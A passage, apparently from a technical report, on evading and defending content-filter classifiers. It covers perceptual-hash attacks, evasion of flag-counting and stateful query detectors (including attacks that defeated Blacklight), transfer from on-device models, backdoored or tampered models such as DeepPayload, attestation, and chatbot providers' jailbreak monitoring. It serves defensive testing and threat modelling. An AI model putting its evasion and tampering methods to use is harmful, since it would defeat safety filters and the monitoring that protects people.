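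Bhatia and Meng proposed putting the finished hash through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Exact matching would still work, because identical hashes would give identical outputs. But a difference of even one bit would produce an unrelated output, so the outputs would no longer show how close two images were. In their tests, this reduced the accuracy of guesses about an image's category to chance and made near-matches much harder to create.

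The defence does nothing against evasion, as they acknowledge. It also wouldn't stop the exact matches that Struppek and colleagues forced, because two equal hashes remain equal after the extra step. A provider that used it would have to give up looser matching, which depends on knowing how close two hashes are.

### Hidden changes to what the filter looks for

An innocent photo can also trigger a filter because someone has secretly changed what the filter looks for. To guard against this, Apple planned to include a hash only if child-safety organizations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Every user worldwide would get the same list as part of the operating system, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that users and auditors could check their copy. Human reviewers would also confirm each match.

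*Bugs in our Pockets* objects that these safeguards depend on Apple's willingness and ability to maintain them. Cooperating governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could get a hash onto the list by both submitting it. Governments could also press Apple to lower the threshold of 30 or search for other material. Apple had given way to governments before, when it moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company.

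An attacker could also hide a target from the people who compile the list by altering a real abuse image so that it had the same hash as, say, a photo of a political protest. Anyone who checked the submission would see abuse material, but the filter would also match the protest photo. Under Apple's plan, the altered image would have to get onto two organizations' lists, and the match would then have to get past the second hash and the reviewers. That makes the attack difficult for an outsider, but less so for a government that could put pressure on everyone involved.

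Filters have had undisclosed targets before. From 2009, China required computer sellers to install Green Dam, which its promoters advertised as a pornography filter. The software also searched for political keywords such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Apple delayed the launch of its own system after researchers published attacks on NeuralHash, according to the 2024 edition of *Bugs in our Pockets*. In December 2022 the company said it had abandoned the plan. In an August 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, it argued that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. These objections were to scanning private data at all, so a more robust hash would not have resolved them.

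The worry about hidden targets became more concrete in 2023, when Jain, Creţu, de Montjoye and a colleague trained a perceptual-hashing network that could recognize a chosen person's face while still detecting copies of known images. An auditor who inspected only the list of prohibited images could miss this, because the hidden function is in the network's weights. A classifier that judges new images has no such list, so an auditor would have to test the model itself for hidden targets.

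## Comparing the device with a cloud filter: offline probing and transfer

An attacker who wants an altered photo to pass a filter usually has to try many versions, and the filter catches some of them. The provider of a cloud filter can limit these failed attempts, link them and punish the attacker, but it never sees attempts made on a private copy. This is one of the best security arguments for a cloud filter, but it is weaker if an image refined on the device also passes the cloud filter.

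### What a failed attempt costs on a server

Researchers long measured a black-box attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a security filter. A social network hardly notices a user who uploads a thousand holiday photos, but it may suspend one who uploads ten images that its filter flags. They therefore write the attacker's cost as

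total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c₁,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c₁ is the much larger cost of one that the filter flags.

In a test on a general image classifier, the existing attacks needed between 328 and 9,731 queries for a typical image, and the classifier put 50% to 84% of those in the category the attacker was trying to escape. An attacker who sees only verdicts has to search for the boundary between allowed and blocked inputs, which means repeatedly submitting inputs that get blocked.

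Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, which usually meant making more queries overall. They tried one on a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. The original attack needed 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, to get half of the images past the detector without changing any colour value by more than 32 out of 255. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The changes were visible but didn't hide what the image showed.

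To convert these figures into accounts, they used Meta's published rules, under which seven violations bring a one-day ban on posting. The redesigned attack would use up about 12 accounts per image and the original about 25. These account counts are calculated because the detector tested was a commercial service that expects explicit images and doesn't penalize anyone for sending them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker switches accounts instead of waiting out the one-day ban. An attacker who kept using the same account would face longer bans, reaching 30 days after ten violations, and could eventually lose the account.

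The attacker has to repeat the attack for every new image. For 100 images, the redesigned attack would make about 7,900 flagged queries, enough to restrict more than 1,100 accounts, and only about half of the images would pass within the limit. Another redesigned attack, which limited the overall size of the change, cut flagged queries by less than half but needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones.

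Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging a defense by how many flagged queries an attacker must make before succeeding. A high count gives no protection when the attacker is querying an offline copy, because flags there have no consequences for the attacker. Hiding the weights doesn't change this because, as they point out, attacks that need only the classifier's decisions also work on a model behind hardware protections if the attacker has the device.

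### Recognizing related queries

A server can look for an attack without waiting for flags. An attacker adjusting one image sends many near-copies of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to spot these near-copies. The software reduces each query to a fingerprint, compares it with the stored ones, and acts if it is too close to them.

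Their system kept a separate history for each account and banned the account when it found a match, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading queries over many accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all users and rejects it if it is too similar. Its developers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded. Because the shared history fills up, Blacklight clears it about once a day. The developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

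*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that this confidence was premature. Feng and colleagues attacked Blacklight, the original system, and two others with the defenses fully active. Each rejection revealed something about what the system counted as similar, and the attack used this information to keep later queries far enough apart. Its success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets, and it stayed high when they modified the defenses to resist it.

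A provider could respond by treating less similar queries as related, but innocent users send similar images too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticizes systems that compare queries one pair at a time for raising false alarms and for being vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

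Related-query detection can also slow down someone training an imitation of the server's model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such defense forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. Needing that many accounts would deter a curious student, but probably not a business that buys accounts in bulk.

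A filter on a server has an advantage over one on the device even when an attacker defeats the provider's detector. Feng and colleagues' attacker still had to send every query to the provider, which could keep the records, improve its detector and search the old queries again.

### What AI developers say about monitoring accounts

Companies that run large chatbots have recently described how they use this advantage. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, set out a plan to combine real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that later search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The later search also covers failed attempts, so these can expose an attacker too. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* adds that the company can withdraw a single tool from accounts that show signs of misuse.

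In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and that its monitoring takes in more context for those users. An attacker's early failures can therefore make later attempts harder, whereas a copied classifier treats every attempt the same way.

OpenAI also tries to keep banned users from returning. According to its *Our commitment to community safety*, a ban can extend to a user's other accounts, and the company takes steps to detect new ones. OpenAI's *Safety checks* covers people who use its models through another company's app. OpenAI can use an identifier to block an individual user, expects the app's developer to keep that user from opening a new account, and may cut off the developer's whole organization after repeated violations.

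According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people were probing a filter or how many of those people the company missed.

Organized attackers can keep operating despite many bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. One reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic linked accounts through signs such as shared payment methods and synchronized timing, and it caught one of the three campaigns while it was still under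 way.

Those campaigns show that a provider can't assume accounts are scarce. They are an imperfect guide to attacks on a content filter, though, because each of their requests looked harmless on its own, whereas someone probing a nudity filter keeps sending images that the filter flags.

### A worked example: 10,000 queries

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 queries to get one prohibited image past a filter, the filter flags half of them, and the provider closes an account after 20 flags. Online, the attacker is flagged 5,000 times and loses 250 accounts. Searching offline on a copied model loses no accounts, and if the model takes a twentieth of a second per image, the search takes a little over eight minutes.

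The figure of 250 changes a great deal with the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption changed | Accounts used up |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| The filter flags only 5% of the queries | 25 |
| The provider closes accounts after 7 flags | 715 |
| The attack needs 79 flagged queries, as in the test on the commercial detector | 4 |
| The provider recognizes all the accounts as one person's | The attack ends after about 40 queries |
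| The attacker works on a private copy | 0 |

The example also assumes that flags never expire. If they lapsed after a month, an attacker with 50 accounts could stop at 19 flags on each, wait for the flags to lapse, and repeat, finishing in the sixth month without losing an account. The price of an account also matters. At $1 each, 250 accounts are a minor expense, but if each one requires a different person's identity document, the attack may not be worth attempting.

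A provider can't simply make the rule stricter, because innocent users collect flags too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a user who uploaded 10,000 family photos over several years would collect about 20 flags and lose the account. The provider would need to let flags expire, have a person check them, or count only those that come close together, and each of these changes would let an attacker have some uploads flagged without losing the account.

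The comparison also understates the device's disadvantage if the attacker has the weights, because someone who can compute gradients doesn't need 10,000 blind attempts. A provider using the example should replace its numbers with measured ones, starting with how many flagged queries testers needed against the real server.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An offline search helps against a server only if its result transfers. The invented four-feature classifier from the section on known weights can show what transfer depends on. Lowering features A, B and D by 0.05 and raising C by the same amount reduced an item's score from 0.85 to 0.78, below the threshold of 0.80. Suppose two other classifiers with the same threshold also give the original item a score of 0.85.

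| Classifier | Weights for A, B, C and D | Score after the same changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the attacker copied | 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.78 | Passes |
| A related classifier | 0.4, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 | 0.785 | Passes |
| An unrelated classifier | 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.84 | Flagged |

The related classifier's weights differ in size but have the same signs, so every change still pushes the score down. In the unrelated classifier, the weights on B and C have the opposite signs, so those two changes push the score up. The attacker could still get the item past this classifier by making the same changes more than five times as large, if nobody would notice. An attack may therefore fail to transfer because the models differ, or only because the attacker made the changes as small as possible.

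### Identical copies on many devices

When the attacker's phone and the victim's phone run the same version of a classifier and prepare inputs the same way, the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different model. The attacker can test an input on their own phone to learn in advance how the victim's phone will classify it. The attack can then fail only if something goes wrong in delivering the input.

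Identical models are common in Android apps. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) searched 62,822 apps and extracted 267 models in Google's main format for phones. Of these, 182 (68%) were copies of models from one Google framework for tasks such as reading text. *Smart App Attack* (2022) searched 63,112 apps and found 1,345 models, of which 1,120 (83%) came unchanged from that framework.

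None of these was a guardrail, so the percentages don't show how often guardrails are shared. Where a guardrail is shared, an offline search takes the same effort however many victims there are. If a scammer spends a week on a page that passes one copy, and the page reaches a million people, that is less than a second of work per person.

### Models built on the same public base

Training an image model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers adapt a public one instead. They may add a new final layer and leave the rest unchanged, or also retrain some of the existing layers. Either way, the result can keep many of the public model's weaknesses, and anyone can download that model and study it with full access.

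Huang, Hu and Chen set aside the 182 identical models and compared the other 85 with Google's public collection. Of these, 43 had a structure more than 80% similar to that of a public model. They then chose ten models, found ten images for each, and made adversarial examples with 11 kinds of attack. They computed the attacks on the public model that each app's developer had built on and, as a control, on a randomly chosen public model.

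On average, the altered images fooled the app's model 23% of the time when the attacker used the right base and 7% of the time with a random one. On six of the ten models, the random base never worked. The average success rate on the most resistant app was 4%, though the study describes all ten apps as successfully attacked.

Attack success rose with similarity to the public base, with a correlation of 0.93. That figure probably overstates the effect of similarity. The two models closest to their base, which identified Pokémon characters and skin cancers, were also the easiest to fool using a random base, with success rates of 20% and 31%, so they may simply have been fragile. Knowing the right base raised success by about 25 percentage points for each of them, and by just as much for a model with only 48% similarity. With ten images per model, these comparisons are rough.

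*Smart App Attack* describes a stronger attack in which the attacker also trains a stand-in model for the app's particular task. The researchers identified 53 apps with models adapted from a public base model and succeeded against 38 of them (72%). The other 15 weren't necessarily more robust, since the reported reasons for failure include missing label files, which the researchers needed to choose a target, and too few training images for unusual tasks such as recognizing prostate cancer.

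The 72% is the share of apps that altered images could fool without a person noticing the changes. The success rate per image varied across the three apps that the study examines closely. The attack fooled the model on 47 of 50 images of skin cancer, 38 of 50 stop signs and 28 of 50 banknotes.

Retraining more of the base gave little protection. On a test model that recognized flowers, the strongest version of the attack succeeded 48% of the time when the developer had retrained none of the base's layers and 56% to 66% of the time when the developer had retrained 10 to 60 of them.

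The shared base matters most when the attacker can't get the guardrail's weights in readable form. An attacker who can get them can more directly convert the guardrail itself into a form with gradients, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the weights are encrypted but the provider has named the base in a blog post or left its name in a file, the attacker can still practise on a fairly similar model. In 2021, Huang, Hu and Chen found no public text or speech models that closely matched the ones in apps. That finding is no longer very reassuring, because text guardrails such as Llama Guard are themselves adapted from language models with public weights.

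### A device model as a stand-in for a cloud filter

A company that runs a large filter on its servers may ship a smaller, related filter on phones. It may train both on the same labelled images, or train the small one to imitate the large one. The attacker can then test images against the phone's filter without anyone noticing and send only the finished image to the server.

The closest published test uses filters from two different companies. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested Google's rule-based phishing filter in Chromium, which Liang and colleagues had cracked earlier. It flagged 305 of their 3,000 phishing sites. They altered all 305 in three ways, each based on a different level of knowledge, and every altered site got past the filter. They then tried the altered sites on TrafficLight,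 a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender that runs partly in the cloud.

TrafficLight had flagged only 32 of the 305 original sites, so the transfer test covers only those.

| What the attacker knew about Google's filter | Altered sites that also got past TrafficLight |
|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 0 of 32 |
| Rules, but not weights | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 26 of 32 |

The attacker who knew most about Google's filter did worst against Bitdefender's. Lei and colleagues explain that full knowledge let the attacker make very small changes tailored to Google's rules. On sites that had scored between 0.9 and 1, this attacker changed an average of 1.65 features, compared with 6.91 for the attacker who knew only the rules and 7.54 for the one who saw only scores. The bigger changes were less specific to Google's filter, and more of them also worked against Bitdefender's.

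The zero therefore gives a provider little reassurance. Those changes were designed to be just large enough to get past Google's filter, and an attacker with the same knowledge could have made larger ones. The 26 of 32 is also hard to interpret. Lei and colleagues couldn't see inside TrafficLight and could only suggest that it might use similar features. They didn't test equally large changes made without reference to Google's filter, so TrafficLight may just be easily confused by heavily altered pages.

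Transfer adds to the danger only for content that the server would otherwise have caught. TrafficLight would have missed the other 273 sites even if the attacker had not altered them.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that attacks prepared without any access to the target system succeeded against language-model safeguards on 33% of clearly harmful requests.

This success rate would be poor for an attack on an offline copy, but it can be serious against a server that counts flags. If 23% of transferred images pass, the attacker collects about 3.3 flags for each success. Under the rule that closes an account after 20 flags, one account would get about six images through, while the 10,000-query attack used 250 accounts to get one through. This estimate assumes that the attacker has plenty of images and doesn't mind which ones pass. For someone who needs one particular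 image to pass, the 77% failure rate matters more.

### What weakens transfer

Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy but limited in success, because they aren't tailored to the target. Several differences between the model used to develop the attack and the target model contribute to this limited success, and a provider controls most of them.

Models trained separately rely on different patterns, which probably helps explain why the surrogates that Zhou and colleagues trained were so much less useful than the phone models themselves. A small filter trained to copy a large one's verdicts could be much closer to its target than these surrogates were.

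A different architecture helps for similar reasons. *Smart App Attack* reports that its method is weaker when the target is built on a different public base model, and recommends that developers train several models on different bases and let them vote. On a phone, however, the attacker would have access to all the voting models and could look for changes that fool most of them. Different bases would be more useful if developers used one for the phone's model and another for the server's.

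Preprocessing can erase small changes to an image before they reach the model. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked accepts only images with whole-number colour values. Their attack needed much larger changes there than on research models, and they think rounding to whole numbers was the likely reason. A server that resizes or compresses images differently from the phone may have a similar effect on changes fitted to the phone's pixel grid, but it won't help much against changes large enough to survive the processing.

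A new version of a model can also break an attack, but retraining a model with the same structure may not. Although Google retrained its phishing filter daily, all 305 of Lei and colleagues' sites got past it when the attacker knew the filter's rules but not its current weights.

### Testing whether the device model endangers the server

A provider has both models, so it can measure this risk before it ships anything. It should start with prohibited items that both models catch in their original form, with each model at its normal threshold. Including items that the server's model already misses would make transfer look more successful than it was.

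The testers then alter copies of these items, with full access to the device model but none to the server. They should try several sizes of change, including some much larger than needed to evade the device model, because the smallest changes were the ones that failed against Bitdefender. They send each altered item to the server once, by the same route as a user's upload, so that the test includes compression and any other checks.

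The resulting miss rate means little without controls, because an attacker can already download public models and some server filters may fail after almost any change. The testers should also send the server two control sets of copies, with changes of the same size. Here are invented results for 400 items, with the rates in the last two rows taken from Huang, Hu and Chen's experiment.

| How the testers altered the items | Missed by the server | Share |
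|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8 | 2% |
| An attack computed on an unrelated public model | 28 | 7% |
| An attack computed on the device model | 92 | 23% |

If the device model shipped, the attacker could get 64 more of the 400 items through than with the public model, a difference of 16 percentage points. With 400 items, chance could shift that difference by about 5 points either way. The testers would learn almost nothing from only ten items.

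An attacker may also start the search on the device model and finish it on the server. The provider should have testers attack the server with and without the device model and compare how many flagged queries they make before succeeding. If the number falls from 80 to 5, account limits that looked adequate will no longer stop many attackers, even if few images transfer on the first attempt.

The same tests should cover innocent items that testers alter to look prohibited, because a false flag that transfers to the server could lead to a report. If either test shows a large gap, the provider can rebuild the device model from a different base and separate training data, then measure again. It should do this before release, because it can't recall copies attackers have already made.

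## Checking what happens if the classifier or its verdict is altered

The attacks described so far change the content but not the classifier. An attacker may be able to change the software instead, so a threat model should also list each place where someone could tamper with the check and what would stop or reveal tampering there.

### From the camera to the blur

A photo filter works only if six steps all go as the provider intended.

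| Step | What an attacker could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content supplied | The picture that reaches the app | The classifier scores something other than the real photo |
| Preprocessing | Resizing, rotation or colour scaling | The classifier scores a distorted copy |
| Model file | The weights or structure | Scores are wrong, either always or only for chosen content |
| Running program | The code that loads and runs the model | The model never runs, or a different one does |
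| Verdict | The score, the threshold or the message carrying the result | The app treats a flagged photo as safe |
| Action | The code that blurs, blocks or reports | Nothing follows a correct verdict |

A perfect classifier is useless on a phone that ignores its verdict. Suppose a classifier catches every prohibited image, but 2% of owners have altered their phones to skip the blur, and those owners handle 60% of the prohibited images. The filter then blocks only 40% of them. More generally, the share it blocks is

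detection rate × share of prohibited content on devices where the other steps still work.

With a more realistic detection rate of 80%, the filter in this example would block 32% of prohibited images. Raising the detection rate to 95% would increase that to 38%. Halving the share of prohibited images on altered phones, from 60% to 30%, would increase it to 56%, even with the detection rate still at 80%. This provider would therefore gain more from making tampering harder than from improving the model.

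### What researchers have managed to alter

Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, attacked Android apps by changing how they prepare images, without changing the models. They collected 517 Google Play apps with on-device models, 320 of which used Google's ML Kit toolkit. Their tool inserted altered code into 261 of the 320 (81.56%). The attack requires no knowledge of a model's structure, so encrypting the weights wouldn't prevent it.

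The 81.56% mainly measures how often the insertion succeeded. The researchers then tested a random sample of the altered apps and found that most no longer worked normally, whatever the input. To affect anyone else, an attacker would have to publish the altered app in a third-party store and wait for people to install it.

An altered model can be harder to notice, because it may misbehave only when the attacker wants it to. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) added hidden behavior to finished models without retraining them. An altered model works normally until a chosen object, such as a warning icon on a sticker, appears in the picture, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance.

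On five widely used image models, the addition reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and took less than 2 milliseconds per image. A provider who tested an altered copy on ordinary photos could easily overlook a change that small. The headline success rate of 93.5% includes cases where the model correctly ignored a photo without the trigger, so the hidden part was less reliable at detecting the trigger itself. The model recognized the warning icon in 89.3% of the photos that contained it, and a handwritten sign in only 58.1%.

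Li and colleagues also tried the attack on 116 apps from Google Play. Of these, 54 (46.6%) ran normally with the altered model inside. The attack failed on another 34 because they had some protection against repackaging, such as refusing to run if the developer's signature didn't match. The other 28 failures were technical, and the researchers expected an attacker could overcome most of them.

One of the 54 was a parental control app for children's phones with more than 500,000 downloads, and the study mentions adult content filtering as one use of such models. This is closer to a guardrail than what most tampering research examines. The researchers also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and none raised an alert. Antivirus programs mostly look for suspicious code, and the attack had changed only the model.

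A more recent system, TYPHON, changes selected weights without adding anything to the model's structure. Huang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TYPHON, write in their survey that it can make a model perform badly or respond to a hidden trigger while staying accurate on ordinary inputs, but they give no success rate. They think the hardest part is finding the few weights that matter among a very large number.

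### Your own phone and somebody else's

Owners can alter any of the six steps on their own phones, so they have little use for hidden triggers.

An outsider has to get altered software onto the victim's phone and keep the victim from noticing. The phone's own protections make this harder, since an official app store distributes the developer's version and a signature check can stop an altered one from running. An attacker who owns the phone may be able to turn these protections off. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a protection was tested on a victim's phone or on the attacker's own, because one that works well against outsiders may not stop the owner.

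Two cases fall between an attack by the device's owner and one by a stranger. A child being blackmailed, as in the UK proposals, might install altered software on the blackmailer's instructions. A supplier could also sell a provider a model that already contains hidden behavior. The provider would then sign and distribute it in good faith, and every later integrity check would pass. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to get ready-made models only from suppliers they trust and to check the model's signature each time the app runs.

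### Who vouches for what

Integrity checks build on one another, and each covers a different part of the system.

| Check | Who vouches | What it measures | Who checks | What a pass doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The provider, by recording the expected value | The model file | Usually the app | That the checking code is intact |
| Signed model | The provider, with a private key | The model file | The app or operating system | That the app uses the model, or that the model was sound when the provider signed it |
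| Verified boot | The device manufacturer | The operating system as it starts | The hardware, then each stage of startup | That the running system has no security holes |
| Play Integrity | Google | The app, the device and the account | The developer's server | That the classifier received real content |
| App Attest | Apple | A key created by the app on that device | The developer's server | That the operating system is intact |

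The simplest check is to compare hashes. The provider computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, and the app computes it again before loading the model. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would catch the models altered by DeepPayload, which an accuracy test might miss. But an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the expected hash.

A digital signature solves that problem. The provider signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves its own computers, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. The attacker can't sign a new model, but on a device they control, they may be able to remove the check or substitute their own public key.

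Verified boot moves the check below the app. Code built into the hardware checks the manufacturer's signature on the first startup program, which checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If the owner unlocks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, the phone can run a system that the manufacturer never signed. Apps on the phone can't reliably detect this on their own, because the altered system controls the information they receive.

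Attestation lets a server find out instead. With App Attest, according to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, it works as follows:

1. The server sends the app a random, one-time challenge.
2. The app creates a pair of cryptographic keys on the device, and Apple's service issues a certificate for the public key. The certificate is tied to the challenge and accompanies data that identifies the app.
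3. The server confirms that the certificate comes from Apple, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the app is the right one. It also checks the app's version and whether it came from the App Store.
4. The server stores the public key. When the app later makes an important request, it signs the request with the private key and includes a counter that must be higher than last time.

The challenge and the counter stop an attacker from recording a valid answer and sending it again.

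Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a check that can be tied to each request. The app asks Google for an integrity verdict, which assesses the app and the device, and includes a digest, a short fingerprint of the request it is about to make. The developer's server confirms that the digest matches the request and decides what to do, since Google's service doesn't block anyone. If the digest covers the classifier's verdict, the server can tell whether anyone changed that verdict after the app sent it.

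The device part of the result has several levels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes the current rules, which date from May 2025:

- The "basic" level shows only that the check took place on a physical Android device. A phone whose owner has taken full control of the system can still pass, and Google can't guarantee that it isn't answering on behalf of another device.
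- The "device" level also requires a locked bootloader and a system image from a certified manufacturer, with evidence from the hardware.
- The "strong" level adds a security update within the past year.

A provider that accepts the basic level would let in many of the owners it is worried about, but requiring the strong level would shut out people whose phones are just old. Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce the number of strong results by about 14.5%.

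The German interior ministry's (BMI) guidelines for digital identity wallets are an example of a strict policy. They call for the strong level on Android 13 and later, an app that Google Play recognizes, the developer's own signing key and a minimum app version. The minimum version would also help a guardrail, because it stops an attacker from going back to an old copy with a known weakness.

### What a pass leaves open

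Both companies describe their services as evidence for a wider risk assessment. Google advises developers not to rely on Play Integrity alone, and reports that large-scale abusers commonly generate valid results on real devices and pass them to bots running elsewhere. Google can tell developers how many requests a device has made in the past hour, which helps them detect this. It describes its separate anti-tamper protection as making alterations to apps "harder and costlier" rather than impossible.

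Apple's *DeviceCheck* warns that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". A developer's post on Apple's forum, *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, quotes Apple's documentation as saying that an altered app can't produce valid answers on a genuine, unmodified device. This stronger assurance is compatible with the warning because it covers only unmodified devices. Apple also warns that one compromised device could supply valid answers for many altered copies of an app, and offers developers a count of the keys certified for each device.

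A more basic limit for a guardrail is that attestation covers the software and hardware but not the content being classified. A genuine app on a genuine phone can still misclassify an adversarial example, or correctly classify a picture that isn't what it seems. If the app downloads its model after installation, the model isn't part of the app that Google recognized, so the provider has to check it separately.

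The server must also have something it can refuse to a phone that fails the check. A messaging service, for example, could decline to deliver the phone's photos. A filter that blurs photos already stored on the phone may never need a server, and then nobody outside the phone would examine the check's result. Delays and request quotas also limit how often an app can run the check. A standard Play Integrity request takes a few hundred milliseconds on average, and by default an app gets 10,000 requests a day across all its users. A service with a million users would need a higher limit even to check each phone once a day, and could hardly check every photo.

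### MMGuard, and checks on the attacker's device

Hua, Li and Wang, who also worked on DeepPayload, describe a defense in *MMGuard* that doesn't need a server for each check. Their tool ties a model to one app in two ways. When the app first uses the model, the app computes the model's hash and stops if the hash is wrong. The tool also changes some of the stored weights so that they work only with a secret key derived from the app's signature.

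The arithmetic is simple. Before release, the tool subtracts a key number k from each protected weight w. When the model runs, the app adds back its own key number k′, which gives

(w − k) + k′ = w + (k′ − k).

If w is 0.5 and k is 0.3, the file contains 0.2. Adding the right key restores 0.5, while adding a wrong key of 0.7 gives 0.9. Errors like this across a whole layer ruin the model's predictions. In the researchers' demonstration, a stolen copy identified a picture of a table and chairs as a purse.

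Across five test models, the protection added an average of 449 ms when an app first loaded the model, with a range of 112 ms to 952 ms. After that, it added at most 16 ms per image. Users would probably accept the loading delay once, but a filter that must be ready as soon as a photo arrives might need to load its model in advance.

Huang and colleagues report that the tool could automatically protect 37 of 43 real apps (86%), and that most failures came from unsupported models or operations. A short version of the MMGuard paper gives 37 of 58 (64%). Both figures measure how often the tool could add its protection, not how often that protection withstood an attack.

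Huang and colleagues object that the code that generates the key, compares the hashes and restores the weights has to run on the attacker's own phone. The attacker can study that code, change it or watch it run. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the secret and the expected hash on a server or in secure hardware, which makes them harder to find. But the app still has to use them, and the restored weights are as exposed in memory as those of an encrypted model. MMGuard should stop somebody who only swaps in a new model, but it offers much less protection against an owner who can also change the app.

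A guardrail also needs a different response to a failed check. MMGuard stops the model and gives no result, which makes sense for a stolen product, but a device's owner may want a nudity filter to stop working. If the app shows photos whenever the classifier is unavailable, the owner can turn off the filter by damaging the model file. The provider can make the app block every photo until the check passes, but a corrupted download would then block innocent photos too. A reviewer should test which of these happens.

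Other researchers have tried to make the check harder to remove. The 2023 survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes DeepAttest, which hides a device-specific fingerprint in the model's weights. A trusted execution environment stores the expected fingerprint, and the device compares it with the one in the weights when the model runs. A model fails the check if it was copied from another device or altered enough to damage the fingerprint.

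*TamperNN* (2019) checks a model's answers for signs that the model has been altered. In its illustration, subtracting 0.1 from the weights in a small model's first layer visibly moves the boundary between two categories, so some inputs change category. A provider could send such inputs to a deployed model and compare its answers with those of the original. The provider would not need to inspect the model file, but the check assumes that the device runs the same model on the test inputs as on real content.

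### Age checks that Discord's servers couldn't verify

On-device age estimation has the same weakness as a guardrail that runs on the user's device and sends its verdict to a server, and it has been tested much more publicly. The chat service Discord lets users show their age by recording a short video of their face. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, the software runs entirely on the user's device, and Discord receives only an age group. This protects the user's privacy, but the server can't repeat the estimate because it never receives the video.

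In February 2026, Discord announced that it would apply teen settings by default worldwide, so more users might have to prove their age. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* then reported on a tool that, according to its creator, passed the check by showing it a computer-generated man instead of the user's face. If the claim is right, the failure was at the first of the six steps, and the age model may have correctly estimated that the generated man was an adult.

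EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, noted that Discord soon postponed the worldwide launch from March to the second half of the year. Discord also announced stricter rules for its age-check suppliers, including a requirement that face estimation run entirely on the device, which Persona, an early partner, did not meet. This requirement addressed users' privacy worries but did not give the server a way to confirm the result.

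In July, Salivio (2026) reported in *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms* that Discord was testing a new product that also runs on the device. It checks that a live person is in front of the camera, then sends the server the age estimate and data for detecting tampering. This partly corrects the earlier problem by giving Discord evidence that an age group alone didn't provide. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a device owner who can falsify the age estimate can also falsify the tampering data. Secure hardware could make that harder by signing the data, but it still couldn't guarantee that the face was real.

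The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (KGI, Georgetown University, 2026) rates age checks' resistance to circumvention separately from their accuracy. A reviewer should do the same for an on-device classifier. If a server relies on the classifier's verdict, testers should try to make the server accept a false verdict from a device they fully control, and the provider should report how many attempts succeeded and which check stopped the rest.

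## Choosing protections for the model on the device

Integrity checks can show that somebody has altered a classifier, but they don't hide its weights. To hide them, a provider can obfuscate the model or run it in isolated hardware. The provider can also watermark the model to prove later that another product contains a copy. The designers of these protections were mostly thinking of a commercial rival who wants a valuable model without paying for it, so a reviewer has to work out how well each protection works against somebody who only wants to get a photo past a filter.

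### Disguising the model

Obfuscation rewrites a model so that it is harder to understand but still gives the same answers. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that does this automatically for models in Google's phone format. It makes five kinds of change:

- It gives each layer a random name, because the usual names reveal what the layers do.
- It hides the weights from programs that read the model file.
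- It disguises how the network is built.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds layers that have no effect on the result.

Standard software can't run the disguised model, so the tool also builds a custom version of the software that can. In tests on ten models, the disguise defeated the analysis tools of the time, increased storage by about 20% and caused almost no delay.

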